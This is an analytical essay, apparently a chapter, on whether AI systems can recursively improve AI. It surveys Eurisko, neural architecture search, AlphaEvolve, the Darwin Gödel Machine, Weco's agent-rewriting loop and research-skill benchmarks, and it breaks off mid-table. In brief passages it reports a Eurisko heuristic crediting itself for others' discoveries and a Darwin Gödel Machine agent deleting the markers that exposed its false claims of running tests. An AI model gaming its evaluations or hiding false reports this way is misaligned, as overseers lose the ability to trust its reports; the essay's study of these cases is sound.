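Natural selection improved minds without having a mind itself, but it took hundreds of millions of years. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a collection of bounded computer programs could improve AI quickly, even if none of them was generally intelligent.

### Drexler's pool of services

Drexler notes that people now improve AI by devising training algorithms, writing benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), searching for better architectures and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them requires competence at everything. A program that lays out chips, for example, doesn't need to hold a conversation. So developers can automate the tasks one at a time, giving each to a "service", a program that does one kind of job on request. Every service that gets better improves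 the tools the others use, and progress speeds up as services take over more of the work. When they do nearly all of it, the services are collectively improving themselves, although none of them rewrites its own code.

The pool could therefore build a general-purpose agent but does not need one. Drexler thinks that requiring one would make the job harder, because a single program would have to do everything that the separate services do. He also distinguishes learning from competence. A developer can train a program, freeze it and release it, and it keeps working without learning anything more. An AI can therefore design other AI systems without changing at all.

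Drexler shows that no single component of his pool has to be general, but not that the whole pool could be superb at improving AI and poor at everything else. He equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities, and his pool can develop any capability on request, so the pool is generally intelligent by his own definition. Something in the pool also has to choose the experiments and interpret their results, which are the parts of the job that seem to depend most on general ability.

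Drexler expected different services, such as translation and theorem proving, to run on largely distinct systems. Developers still divide work into separate tasks, but they now often use the same language model for them, with different instructions for each.

### Gans's specialists

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans asks whether an AI would risk building specialist AIs of its own. He uses Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. Gans places this AI in a "jungle" economy, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker.

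The paperclip AI starts with no power and has to learn how to get some. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with targeted goals, because specialists learn faster than generalists, an idea he traces to Charles Babbage in 1832. So the paperclip AI needs a specialist in gaining power.

But that specialist would be stronger than its maker and would have a different goal. Suppose the paperclip AI owns 100 tonnes of steel. It can turn all of it into paperclips if it leaves the specialist switched off, but it loses the steel if it switches the specialist on. The paperclip AI has the same control problem with the specialist that humans have with the paperclip AI, so it leaves the specialist off. Gans argues that telling the specialist to hand over whatever it seizes doesn't solve this, because the specialist could never be sure that it had gained enough power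 and would keep spending resources to gain more.

The paperclip AI would still switch on research specialists, since they cannot seize anything. These specialists would have the same reason as the paperclip AI not to switch on a power specialist. Gans therefore expects the AI to keep improving its methods and to acquire resources only through trade.

Gans acknowledges that his argument fails if an AI can improve itself directly and keep its original goals, because it then needs no specialist and the danger returns. A more important problem here is that he has to assume that skill at research doesn't bring power with it. If a research specialist could use its skill to become good at hacking or persuasion, as Bostrom expected, it would threaten the paperclip AI too. Gans works out what would follow if AI-improving skill were separable, so his model can't be evidence that it is.

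### Seed AI

In an early proposal posted to a mailing list, Yudkowsky defined a "seed AI" as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the extra intelligence to redesign itself again. This continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to build new hardware quickly.

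Most of the difficulty is in the word "understands". GCC can rewrite its own code too, but it has no further improvements to make after one pass. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to make nearly all the early improvements, because an AI would need considerable intelligence before its own changes made further ones possible. But he thought it might surpass people at programming before matching them in general, especially if its designers gave it something like a sense for code, as people have for shapes and sounds. A seed AI would thus have uneven abilities, like his imagined *Homo erectus* with a gift for programming, but it would not be as narrow as a chess program.

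### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat made the first well-known attempt at such a loop around 1980, before any of these arguments appeared. His program, Eurisko, worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic might be to look for a more specialised version of an idea that is occasionally very useful but usually isn't. Lenat stored the heuristics in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so the program could apply them to one another. It picked a task, used its heuristics to create a new idea or heuristic, tried that out, and raised or lowered a number that recorded its worth.

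Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game where each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The program ran simulated battles overnight, and each morning Lenat discarded the results that looked useless. He won the American championship in 1981 with a fleet that experienced players thought absurd, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. In *EURISKO* (1983), he attributed about 60 per cent of the first win to himself and 40 per cent to the program.

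The same paper describes a failure in which a heuristic written by Eurisko quickly rose to almost the highest possible worth. Lenat's team found that it had done so by adding its own name to the list of discoverers after other heuristics made valuable discoveries.

Lenat and John Seely Brown later tried to explain the program's successes in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). Small random changes to code usually produce nonsense, but Lenat had chosen a notation in which they often produced something meaningful. Some of the program's skill therefore came from the notation, and the program couldn't invent a better one when the old one stopped yielding ideas. Lenat spent most of his remaining career on a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky treated Eurisko as a self-improvement loop that was fully closed but too weak, since it could change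 even the rules it used to change rules and still stopped making progress.

### Searching for architectures and training rules

Researchers returned to the idea in the 2010s with neural networks and far more computing power. In neural architecture search, one program searches for good designs for another. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google described an influential version in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A controller network designs a new network, choosing details such as the size of each layer and which layers connect. A second program builds that network, trains it and measures its accuracy on images it hasn't seen. High accuracy earns the controller a reward, which makes it more likely to produce similar designs. On a standard test with small photographs, the search trained 12,800 networks, using up to 800 chips at once. The best had an error rate of 3.65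 per cent, about a tenth of a percentage point below the best comparable human design.

Later tests showed that the programs' method of choosing among designs contributed little. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked designs at random from the same sets of options that other researchers' programs had searched. On both of their test problems, random picking did at least as well as a leading search method. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues similarly found in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) that the best-known methods did about as well on average as a random choice. People had drawn up the options and already left out most of the bad ones, so much of the programs' apparent talent for designing networks came from the researchers' own knowledge.

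A learned optimiser replaces a different part of the process, the rule for adjusting a network's numbers during training. In *Learning to Learn by Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent* (2016), Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues built one from a small network. For each number in the network being trained, the optimiser received the direction that would reduce the error and output the size of the next step. An outer training process ran the optimiser on many practice problems and adjusted it so that errors fell faster. It beat the standard hand-written rules on problems like those it was trained on, but stopped working when the researchers changed one simple component of the network it was training.

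To remedy this with more practice, Google researchers trained an optimiser called VeLO on thousands of kinds of problem, using about 4,000 chip-months of computing. In 2022 they reported that it outperformed carefully tuned standard rules on most of their test problems without any tuning of its own. But *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) tested VeLO independently on another set of benchmark problems and found that it did need tuning and was no faster than its competitors.

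All these programs were narrow. The controller could only write network plans, and VeLO could only choose step sizes. Some of the programs found real improvements, so in that sense a narrow system can improve AI systems. But each worked within limits that people had set, and none could move to a different kind of improvement when the first ran out.

### Language models inside a search loop

Systems built since 2025 get their ideas from a general language model. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), needs two things from its user: a program to improve, and an automatic test that scores any version of it. The loop then runs as follows:

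1. The system picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them, with their scores, into a request to a language model.
2. The model suggests changes to the code.
3. The test runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The database stores the promising versions, which feed later requests.

Several of the results sped up Google's own AI work. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another change made a calculation used in training the Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent, or a little under a day for a three-month run. That calculation must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

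AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this creates a feedback loop, but a slow and weak one. The researchers called the gains moderate and said each cycle took months. AlphaEvolve also needs an automatic test for any problem it works on, which rules out much of the research that depends on taste. Its results got worse when the researchers replaced its mix of models with a single small one, so the results depended on the models as well as the search procedure.

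The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues (2025), applies a similar loop to an agent's own code. The agent consists of a language model and a "harness", the surrounding program that controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and what happens to its answers. The system picks an agent from an archive, shows it records of programming tasks it failed, and has it modify its own harness. The system then tests the new agent on the same kind of tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Weaker agents stay in the archive because their descendants sometimes overtake those of the early leaders.

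After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent for the first. On a second test, in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were ones an engineer might make, such as better tools for editing files and producing several solutions to compare. Many of them still helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model. One agent, asked to stop claiming to have run tests that it hadn't run, removed the markers that the researchers used to detect the false claims, a problem similar to one Lenat had encountered.

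### An agent that rewrites research agents

Programming is only part of AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied such a loop to the research itself in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They work at Weco AI, which develops and uses AIDE, the agent they studied, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a score to improve. It tries different versions until it has spent a fixed sum of money, then submits one. Each task involves training machine-learning models, devising methods for hard combinatorial puzzles, or improving other agents' harnesses. In the outer loop, a second agent reads earlier research agents' code and grades, then rewrites the best agent so far. The new version replaces that agent only if it earns a higher grade.

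Two precautions make the grades more believable. Every version gets the same budget, so none can win by using more resources, and the grade comes from data the research agent never sees. The second mattered a great deal, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the scores the agent could see.

In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a version of AIDE that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The researchers call this a sustained trend, though the number of acceptances is weaker evidence of one than it seems. Suppose someone wrote 100 agents independently, with no learning from one to the next, and graded them in random order. The second has a one in two chance of setting a new record, the third one in three, and so on, which gives

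1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

new records on average. The main run had seven, and two further runs had two and four, an average of 4.3. To find out whether building on earlier rewrites helped, one would need a run in which every proposal rewrote the first agent, much as random search provided the comparison for architecture search.

The gains carried over to tests that were not used in the selection, which is the better evidence. Higher is better in every column, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

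| Agent | Puzzle contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | Research code (FML-Bench) | Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.26 ± 0.21 |
| Best after 47 proposals | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.80 ± 0.00 |
| Best after 85 proposals | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.79 ± 0.01 |
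| Engineers' version | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.40 ± 0.19 |

The weather result is the most interesting because none of the selection tasks resembled it, but it comes from a single task with three attempts per agent. On research code, the final agent only matched the engineers' version. On the puzzles, the engineers' version had done no better than the starting agent, so it was easy to beat there. Most of the improvement came in the first half of the run, and only the puzzle score clearly rose between the 47th and 85th proposals.

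The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring attempt and included the whole history of the run in every request to the language model. The final agent divides its effort among five styles of solution, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different style on its best attempt. It also sends the model a short summary instead of the full history, which leaves more of the budget for further attempts. On two of the tests, this made requests about 50 times shorter by the end of a run. Some of its other additions had no effect, such as a rule for choosing the final answer that never changed the choice in any of the runs on outside tests. Another addition repaired a faulty scoring script in one of the tasks, which may explain some of the rise in the grade but does not explain the results in the table.

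Neither loop changed a language model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rewrites, and Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash did the research tasks. The ideas were largely standard. The rejected proposals included separate breeding populations, knockout tournaments and majority votes, all methods with a long published history. The system added a way to try such ideas cheaply and a test that was hard to game. If anything here is specialized, it is the combination of the harness and the test, and neither would produce anything without a model already trained on a vast range of subjects.

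The harness still helps a lot. With a larger budget on the puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final harness, while Anthropic's much more expensive Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original one. On the machine-learning contests, though, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5. Strong models may need less help organising their work, in which case these gains will shrink as models improve.

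### Does a better improver improve faster?

All of these systems get better at tasks, but this isn't yet recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, which requires the improved system to be better at making the next improvement. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) also distinguishes recursive self-improvement from the ordinary kind.

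Learned optimisers are a small but clear example of a narrow system that can improve AI systems. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021), Luke Metz and colleagues used a population of randomly initialised optimisers to train one another, without any hand-written rule. Progress was very slow at first and then sped up, because better optimisers were better at training optimisers. This skill is separable from general intelligence and builds on itself, but it is confined to choosing step sizes. Even with a perfect rule for that, someone else would have to choose the data, architecture and goals.

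Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent wrote all the changes and its descendants were only tested. Its gains tapered off sooner than the full system's, so agents that had become better at programming also seem to have been better at reprogramming agents. However, a single run took about two weeks, and the comparison rests on few runs. The comparison also used the same kind of programming task throughout, so it doesn't show that the improved agents would be better at improving something else.

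In Weco's eight-day run, the engineers' version of AIDE wrote all 99 rewrites, and no accepted rewrite replaced it as the improver, despite the paper's title. Srikanth and colleagues therefore added what they call an ignition test. They let the best agent from the first half of the run drive the outer loop for 50 steps in each of three runs, then did the same with the engineers' version. Both started from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' version. The evolved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the engineers' version after about 40. That would be a large difference if it were real, but with three runs each and wide variation between them, the researchers consider the result inconclusive. They say a decisive test would cost too much.

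The test does show that an agent selected only for doing research tasks can also rewrite research agents about as well as one that engineers spent two years on, which is some evidence that the two jobs use the same skill. But even a clear win would have left the language models unchanged, and a harness can only make better use of the ability a model already has. To improve a system beyond that, a loop has to produce better models, and the only measured contribution of that sort from these recent systems is AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent reduction in Gemini's training time.

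## In current models, does skill at AI research come apart from other abilities?

The language models used in these loops can also translate, write essays and answer medical questions. If skill at improving AI were separable from these models' other abilities, some of them should be much better or worse at AI research than we would expect from their results on other tasks.

### One factor behind many tests

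Researchers look for a general factor in AI models much as psychologists look for one in people. They collect each model's score on each test and rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread. They then compute a weighted total for each model, choosing the test weights that make the totals differ most from model to model. These totals are called the first component. If all the weights are positive, a model with a high total tends to do well on every test.

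The share of the variation that the first component explains depends on how closely the tests agree. If there are n tests and every pair has the same correlation r,

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Five unrelated tests would give a share of 20 per cent, and five tests that all correlate at 0.82 would give 86 per cent.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analysed 29 models and found several related factors. The largest, comprehension, explained 33 per cent of the variation that the tests shared, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Later studies mostly found one dominant factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), a single factor explained 66 per cent of the variation across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*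 (2026) found 75 per cent across 156 models and ten tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90 per cent, but with only 19 models and five tests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this agreement to combine 41 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation that a single score misses. The first component, general capability, explained about half of the variation in the scores. The second was only just distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on it are good at office tasks on a computer but relatively poor at interpreting images and at advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Anthropic had concentrated on programming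 and computer use, so a company's priorities can apparently raise some abilities more than others.

The first component may not reflect any single mechanism inside the models. Among children aged four to sixteen, reading scores would correlate strongly with long jump results because older children are better at both. Models vary in a similar way, since newer ones are usually larger and have had more training. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 between release date and general capability across 757 models. If two tests each correlated that strongly with release date and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.77. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between tests. Single tests probably follow release date less closely than a combined score does, but the general rise over time could still explain most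 of the correlation between tests.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters here because in a contingent world a developer could pay to improve a model's skill at AI research alone.

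### Research scores against general scores

PostTrainBench tests post-training, the part of AI research in which developers turn a network that only continues text into a useful assistant. An agent receives a small language model, ten hours on one chip and a target test, such as competition mathematics, and has to raise the model's score on that test. At the launch of *PostTrainBench* (2026), the best agent scored 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for small models post-trained by their own makers. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports later results, including 33.8 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

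An overall score can hide very uneven performance. In results for one of the small models in *TrainExplorer* (2026), Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on four of the seven target tests. On a fifth, which measures how well a model calls software tools, it scored zero, no better than the untrained model. That zero could come from a single faulty setting, so a gap of a few points in the overall score is weak evidence of a difference in skill.

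PostTrainBench also mixes coding with judgement, since an agent can fail through bad code or a bad choice of experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two by having the model under test only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second model, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist malicious instructions, and each allows 40 hours of computing on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

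Each model is scored by its compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4 scored 0.03. Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.30, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, all above the best expert's level of 1.

These scores follow general ability closely. Among models that were at the frontier when released, ECI accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the multiplier, on a logarithmic scale, if the fitted trend is allowed to change slope once. Before that change, in December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points of ECI. Since then it has doubled with every 4.6, so experimental judgement has grown about three times as fast, relative to general ability, as it did before.

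That could be an early sign that research skill is separating from other abilities, for example if companies had begun to train their models specifically for research. But Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not be doing so yet, and that judgement may be improving because the models are getting better in general. Their other measure, the quality of the final result regardless of the computing used, shows no clear change in trend. Longer reasoning also improves scores without any new training. Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 when it reasoned briefly before each step and 1.29 when it reasoned as long as it could.

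A model with a real gift for AI research should exceed its general level on different kinds of research test. Several models have taken both PostTrainBench and TasteVal, including these four:

| Model | PostTrainBench (%) | TasteVal multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 33.8 | 0.84 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0 | 0.45 |
| Opus 4.7 | 28.6 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2 | 0.47 |

None of the four models looks like a specialist. Kimi K3 comes second on one test and last on the other, although the bottom three are too close on TasteVal to rank with confidence.

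*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested four models on research into the inner workings of neural networks. The models ranked in the same order as on a general index, except that two adjacent models were swapped (a rank correlation of 0.8). With only four models, a match at least this close would happen by chance one time in six.

The gaps are larger between different kinds of research work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that in companies' own tests, models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but seldom solve complex debugging problems.

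### Can models tell which ideas will work?

Researchers have to choose between ideas before they know the results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can do this. They showed the models pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and asked which had done better on most benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the models' training data ended. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a program that searched for related papers. Training raised its accuracy from 52 to 77 per cent.

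As a human baseline, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs on topics they knew, with five people judging each pair. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), while the trained model was right for 29 (64.4 per cent). The researchers spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and 45 pairs are too few to measure the gap precisely. Still, the result suggests that people are poor at judging such pairs, even in their own field.

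This is some of the better evidence that research skill is separable, because narrow training greatly improved one part of research taste. But the same training raised the older GPT-3.5's score only from 45 to 54 per cent. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasoned better and knew more recent research. If so, the specialised skill depended on existing general ability.

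Taste in research directions is harder to test, because nobody knows which direction was best. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), ten people chose between a direction that a paper's authors had recommended and an alternative. They chose the recommended direction in only 58 of 95 cases (61 per cent), so a model that chooses the alternative may not have bad taste.

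*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a broader standard, judging proposals against the ideas that a whole research community went on to publish. Across more than 90,000 proposals, models scored well below human researchers, and producing up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. But what gets published depends on fashion as well as merit, so a model could score badly by proposing good ideas that nobody had thought to try.

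In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models read seven papers, propose small follow-up experiments and rank them. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and three other models judged the results. They considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The experiments that the models ranked first matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would, but not clearly more often than the experiments that the models had written down first. A model may well write its best idea first, so it could have some taste in experiments even though its ranking adds little.

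Originality is another possible weakness. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 final submissions to TasteVal with the published literature, and none contained a component without precedent. Most of the better ones combined known methods in a new way. None of the human experts' submissions contained an unprecedented component either, so the result is not clear evidence of a limit specific to AI models.

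### One model, three kinds of research

Opus 4.8 did the research in three recent studies, so we can compare how the same model performs on different kinds of work. In TasteVal, it worked on a fixed problem and received a score after each attempt. Its multiplier was 0.84 (range 0.45 to 1.78), roughly level with the best human attempts.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents more freedom to choose a method. The agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures, which are behaviours that developers do not want, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever they say. For each failure, five agents running on Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, devising ways to retrain a small model, testing them and sharing the results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The top-scoring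 methods reduced all ten failures, even on tests that the agents had never seen, and largely preserved the small models' general abilities.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods and submit the best of about 150, while each researcher submitted an idea without seeing any results. Chen and colleagues, two of whom have ties to Anthropic, which makes Opus 4.8, do not treat it as a direct contest. Agents that they started from the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so the agents apparently didn't need human direction on problems of this kind.

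The third study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with no score to raise. One paper was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further money for chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed its work as they would any conference submission.

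The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical fault but one, although nine of the eleven colleagues who made forecasts expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their budget for running costs unspent.

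The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than redesigning the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

The same model did about as well as experts on one kind of AI research and failed at another. The most likely reason is that in the first two studies, someone had already decided what would count as success. A smaller experiment in TasteVal supports this. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

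The studies differ in other ways too. A leading conference has high standards that many human submissions don't meet. The reviewers in the third study knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The sample was only two papers, and newer models may do better, since Opus 5.5's multiplier is nearly three times Opus 4.8's.

Even if the weakness is real, it may not be specific to AI research. An agent that stops exploring too soon and can't tell whether its work is good enough would probably also write poor history or poor legal opinions. In that case, the important division would be between well-defined and open-ended work in every field, and the trial would not show that AI research is a separate skill. Testing this would require giving the same agents equally open-ended questions in other subjects.

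### What the companies report

AI companies can observe far more research than outsiders can. In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition includes the kind of work that Opus 4.8 did well, but not the kind it did badly. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

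In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), however, Ramez Naam, the software engineer who described Intel's feedback loop, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, OpenAI's models have been improving at other things without improving much at the company's own research. Forecasters usually imagine the reverse, with skill at AI research improving faster than other abilities.

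Anthropic published its own index the same month. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. However, the index measures how much work people hand over, which depends on their trust in the model and the quality of their tools as well as the model's ability. Judging whether skill at AI research is separate from other abilities would require a similar index for other departments. If Claude's share of legal or sales work had risen just as fast, that would suggest a general gain.

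### Training a model on AI research alone

Gao and colleagues have done half of the direct test of separability by training models only on one kind of AI research, post-training. They built 281 post-training tasks, mostly from published research, and had frontier models work through them. They kept 324 sessions in which the frontier model avoided common mistakes and clearly improved the small model it was post-training, then trained two open models on those sessions.

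The larger model, with 35 billion parameters, rose from 13.1 to 30.0 per cent on PostTrainBench. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 per cent in the same set-up. Narrow training can therefore bring a fairly weak model level with a much stronger one at a substantial piece of AI research. But Gao and colleagues did not report whether the model's mathematics, writing or legal reasoning also changed, so the result is consistent with skill at AI research being either separate or part of general ability.

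Much of what the model learned looks like knowledge of the field. Before training, it completed at least one successful training run in 15 of 28 cases, and afterwards it did so in all 28. For example, it learned to check the setting that controls when a language model stops writing, which other agents often overlook. It did well when the target was school mathematics, science or health, which its training tasks covered well. It did worse on competition mathematics and open-ended conversation, where the records contained few examples of success.

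The smaller model, with 9 billion adjustable numbers, gained only 8.7 points from the training, while the larger one gained 16.9. GPT-3.5 also gained less than GPT-4.1 from studying pairs of research ideas. Two comparisons are limited evidence, but both suggest that narrow training works better when it starts from a more capable model. *MLExpert* (2026), a specialist in machine-learning engineering, was trained on general coding and tool use before research tasks, apparently for this reason.

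Some training also improves performance on tasks it did not include. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), researchers trained a model on long tasks that involved software tools but no software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real programming problems, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. Training on AI research might also improve other abilities, because it too teaches an agent to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes.

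A full experiment would start from a more capable model. Besides the trained and unchanged copies, it would need a third that did the same amount of training in another demanding field, such as law. Examiners would then test all three on unfamiliar AI research problems, including open questions like those that Kirgis and colleagues used, and on a wide range of other work. For the copy trained on AI research, they would calculate

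spillover = average gain on other work / gain on AI research

with both gains in standard deviations, so that different tests are comparable. If the model gained 2 standard deviations at AI research and 0.1 elsewhere, the spillover would be 0.05, and the skill would be separable for practical purposes. If it gained 1.6 elsewhere, the spillover would be 0.8, and improving AI research would mean improving nearly everything. The copy trained in law would show how much spillover any demanding training produces.

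The experimenters should also repeat the procedure with a weaker starting model. If that model learned the routine work but not how to handle open questions, the skill would require high general ability to begin with, even if training in it did not raise that ability further. Gao and colleagues have released their training data, so another group could start with a cheap version of the experiment for post-training. They could train the same open model on the data and test it on mathematics, law and writing before and after.

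## Can one organisation specialise in the insights that improve AI?

A company that was exceptionally good at AI research would gain a lasting lead only if it found things its rivals didn't know and couldn't soon learn. Whether it could do so depends on what the useful insights are like and how companies compete, as well as the company's talent.

### What lets one competitor outrun the rest

In a 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He listed 15 factors that affect how far the best product will exceed the average one, such as how much the firms' resources differ, how many firms compete, and whether customers want what everyone else uses. Four of the factors matter most for AI research.

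Hanson calls a design "lumpy" if its quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose ten firms make a product that reviewers mark out of 100, and each firm has an even chance of getting each choice right. If a single choice is worth all 100 marks, about half the firms score 100 and the rest score 0. If there are 100 choices worth one mark each, the average firm scores 50 and the best of the ten scores only about 58.

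Leaked information also keeps competitors close, because it lets firms copy whoever is ahead. Interdependence does too, because a winner that buys parts from other firms shares its gains with them. But cumulative advantage can widen a small lead, if winning one round brings money or better tools for the next.

Hanson's example of a very large gap is the origin of life, when one form of life eliminated all trace of any other. The first farmers and industrialists, by contrast, had small leads. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list but added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AI systems would have more cumulative advantage than human teams that make tools.

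### Two large insights and many small ones

AI research has a long enough public record to check how much of its progress came from a few large advances. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic progress cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later tried to identify the inventions responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

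Researchers trained small language models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to perform equally well. Most replacements changed the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the newer components together reduced the computing power needed by only a factor of 7.9, perhaps because some of them solve the same problems.

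Gundlach and colleagues then compared whole designs at several sizes. Before 2017, the leading design for language was the LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A transformer can compare any word directly with any other. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest standard, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. The gap widens with scale, so the same invention is worth far more to a company with a large budget.

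The other invention that became more valuable with scale was a better way to divide a training budget between a larger network and more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase into a larger network. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that network and text should grow in equal proportion. With 100 times the computing power, the network would be about 29 times larger and trained on 3.5 times as much text under OpenAI's recipe, but ten times larger and trained on ten times as much text under DeepMind's.

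Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the training budgets of 2023:

| Change | Saving in computing power | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
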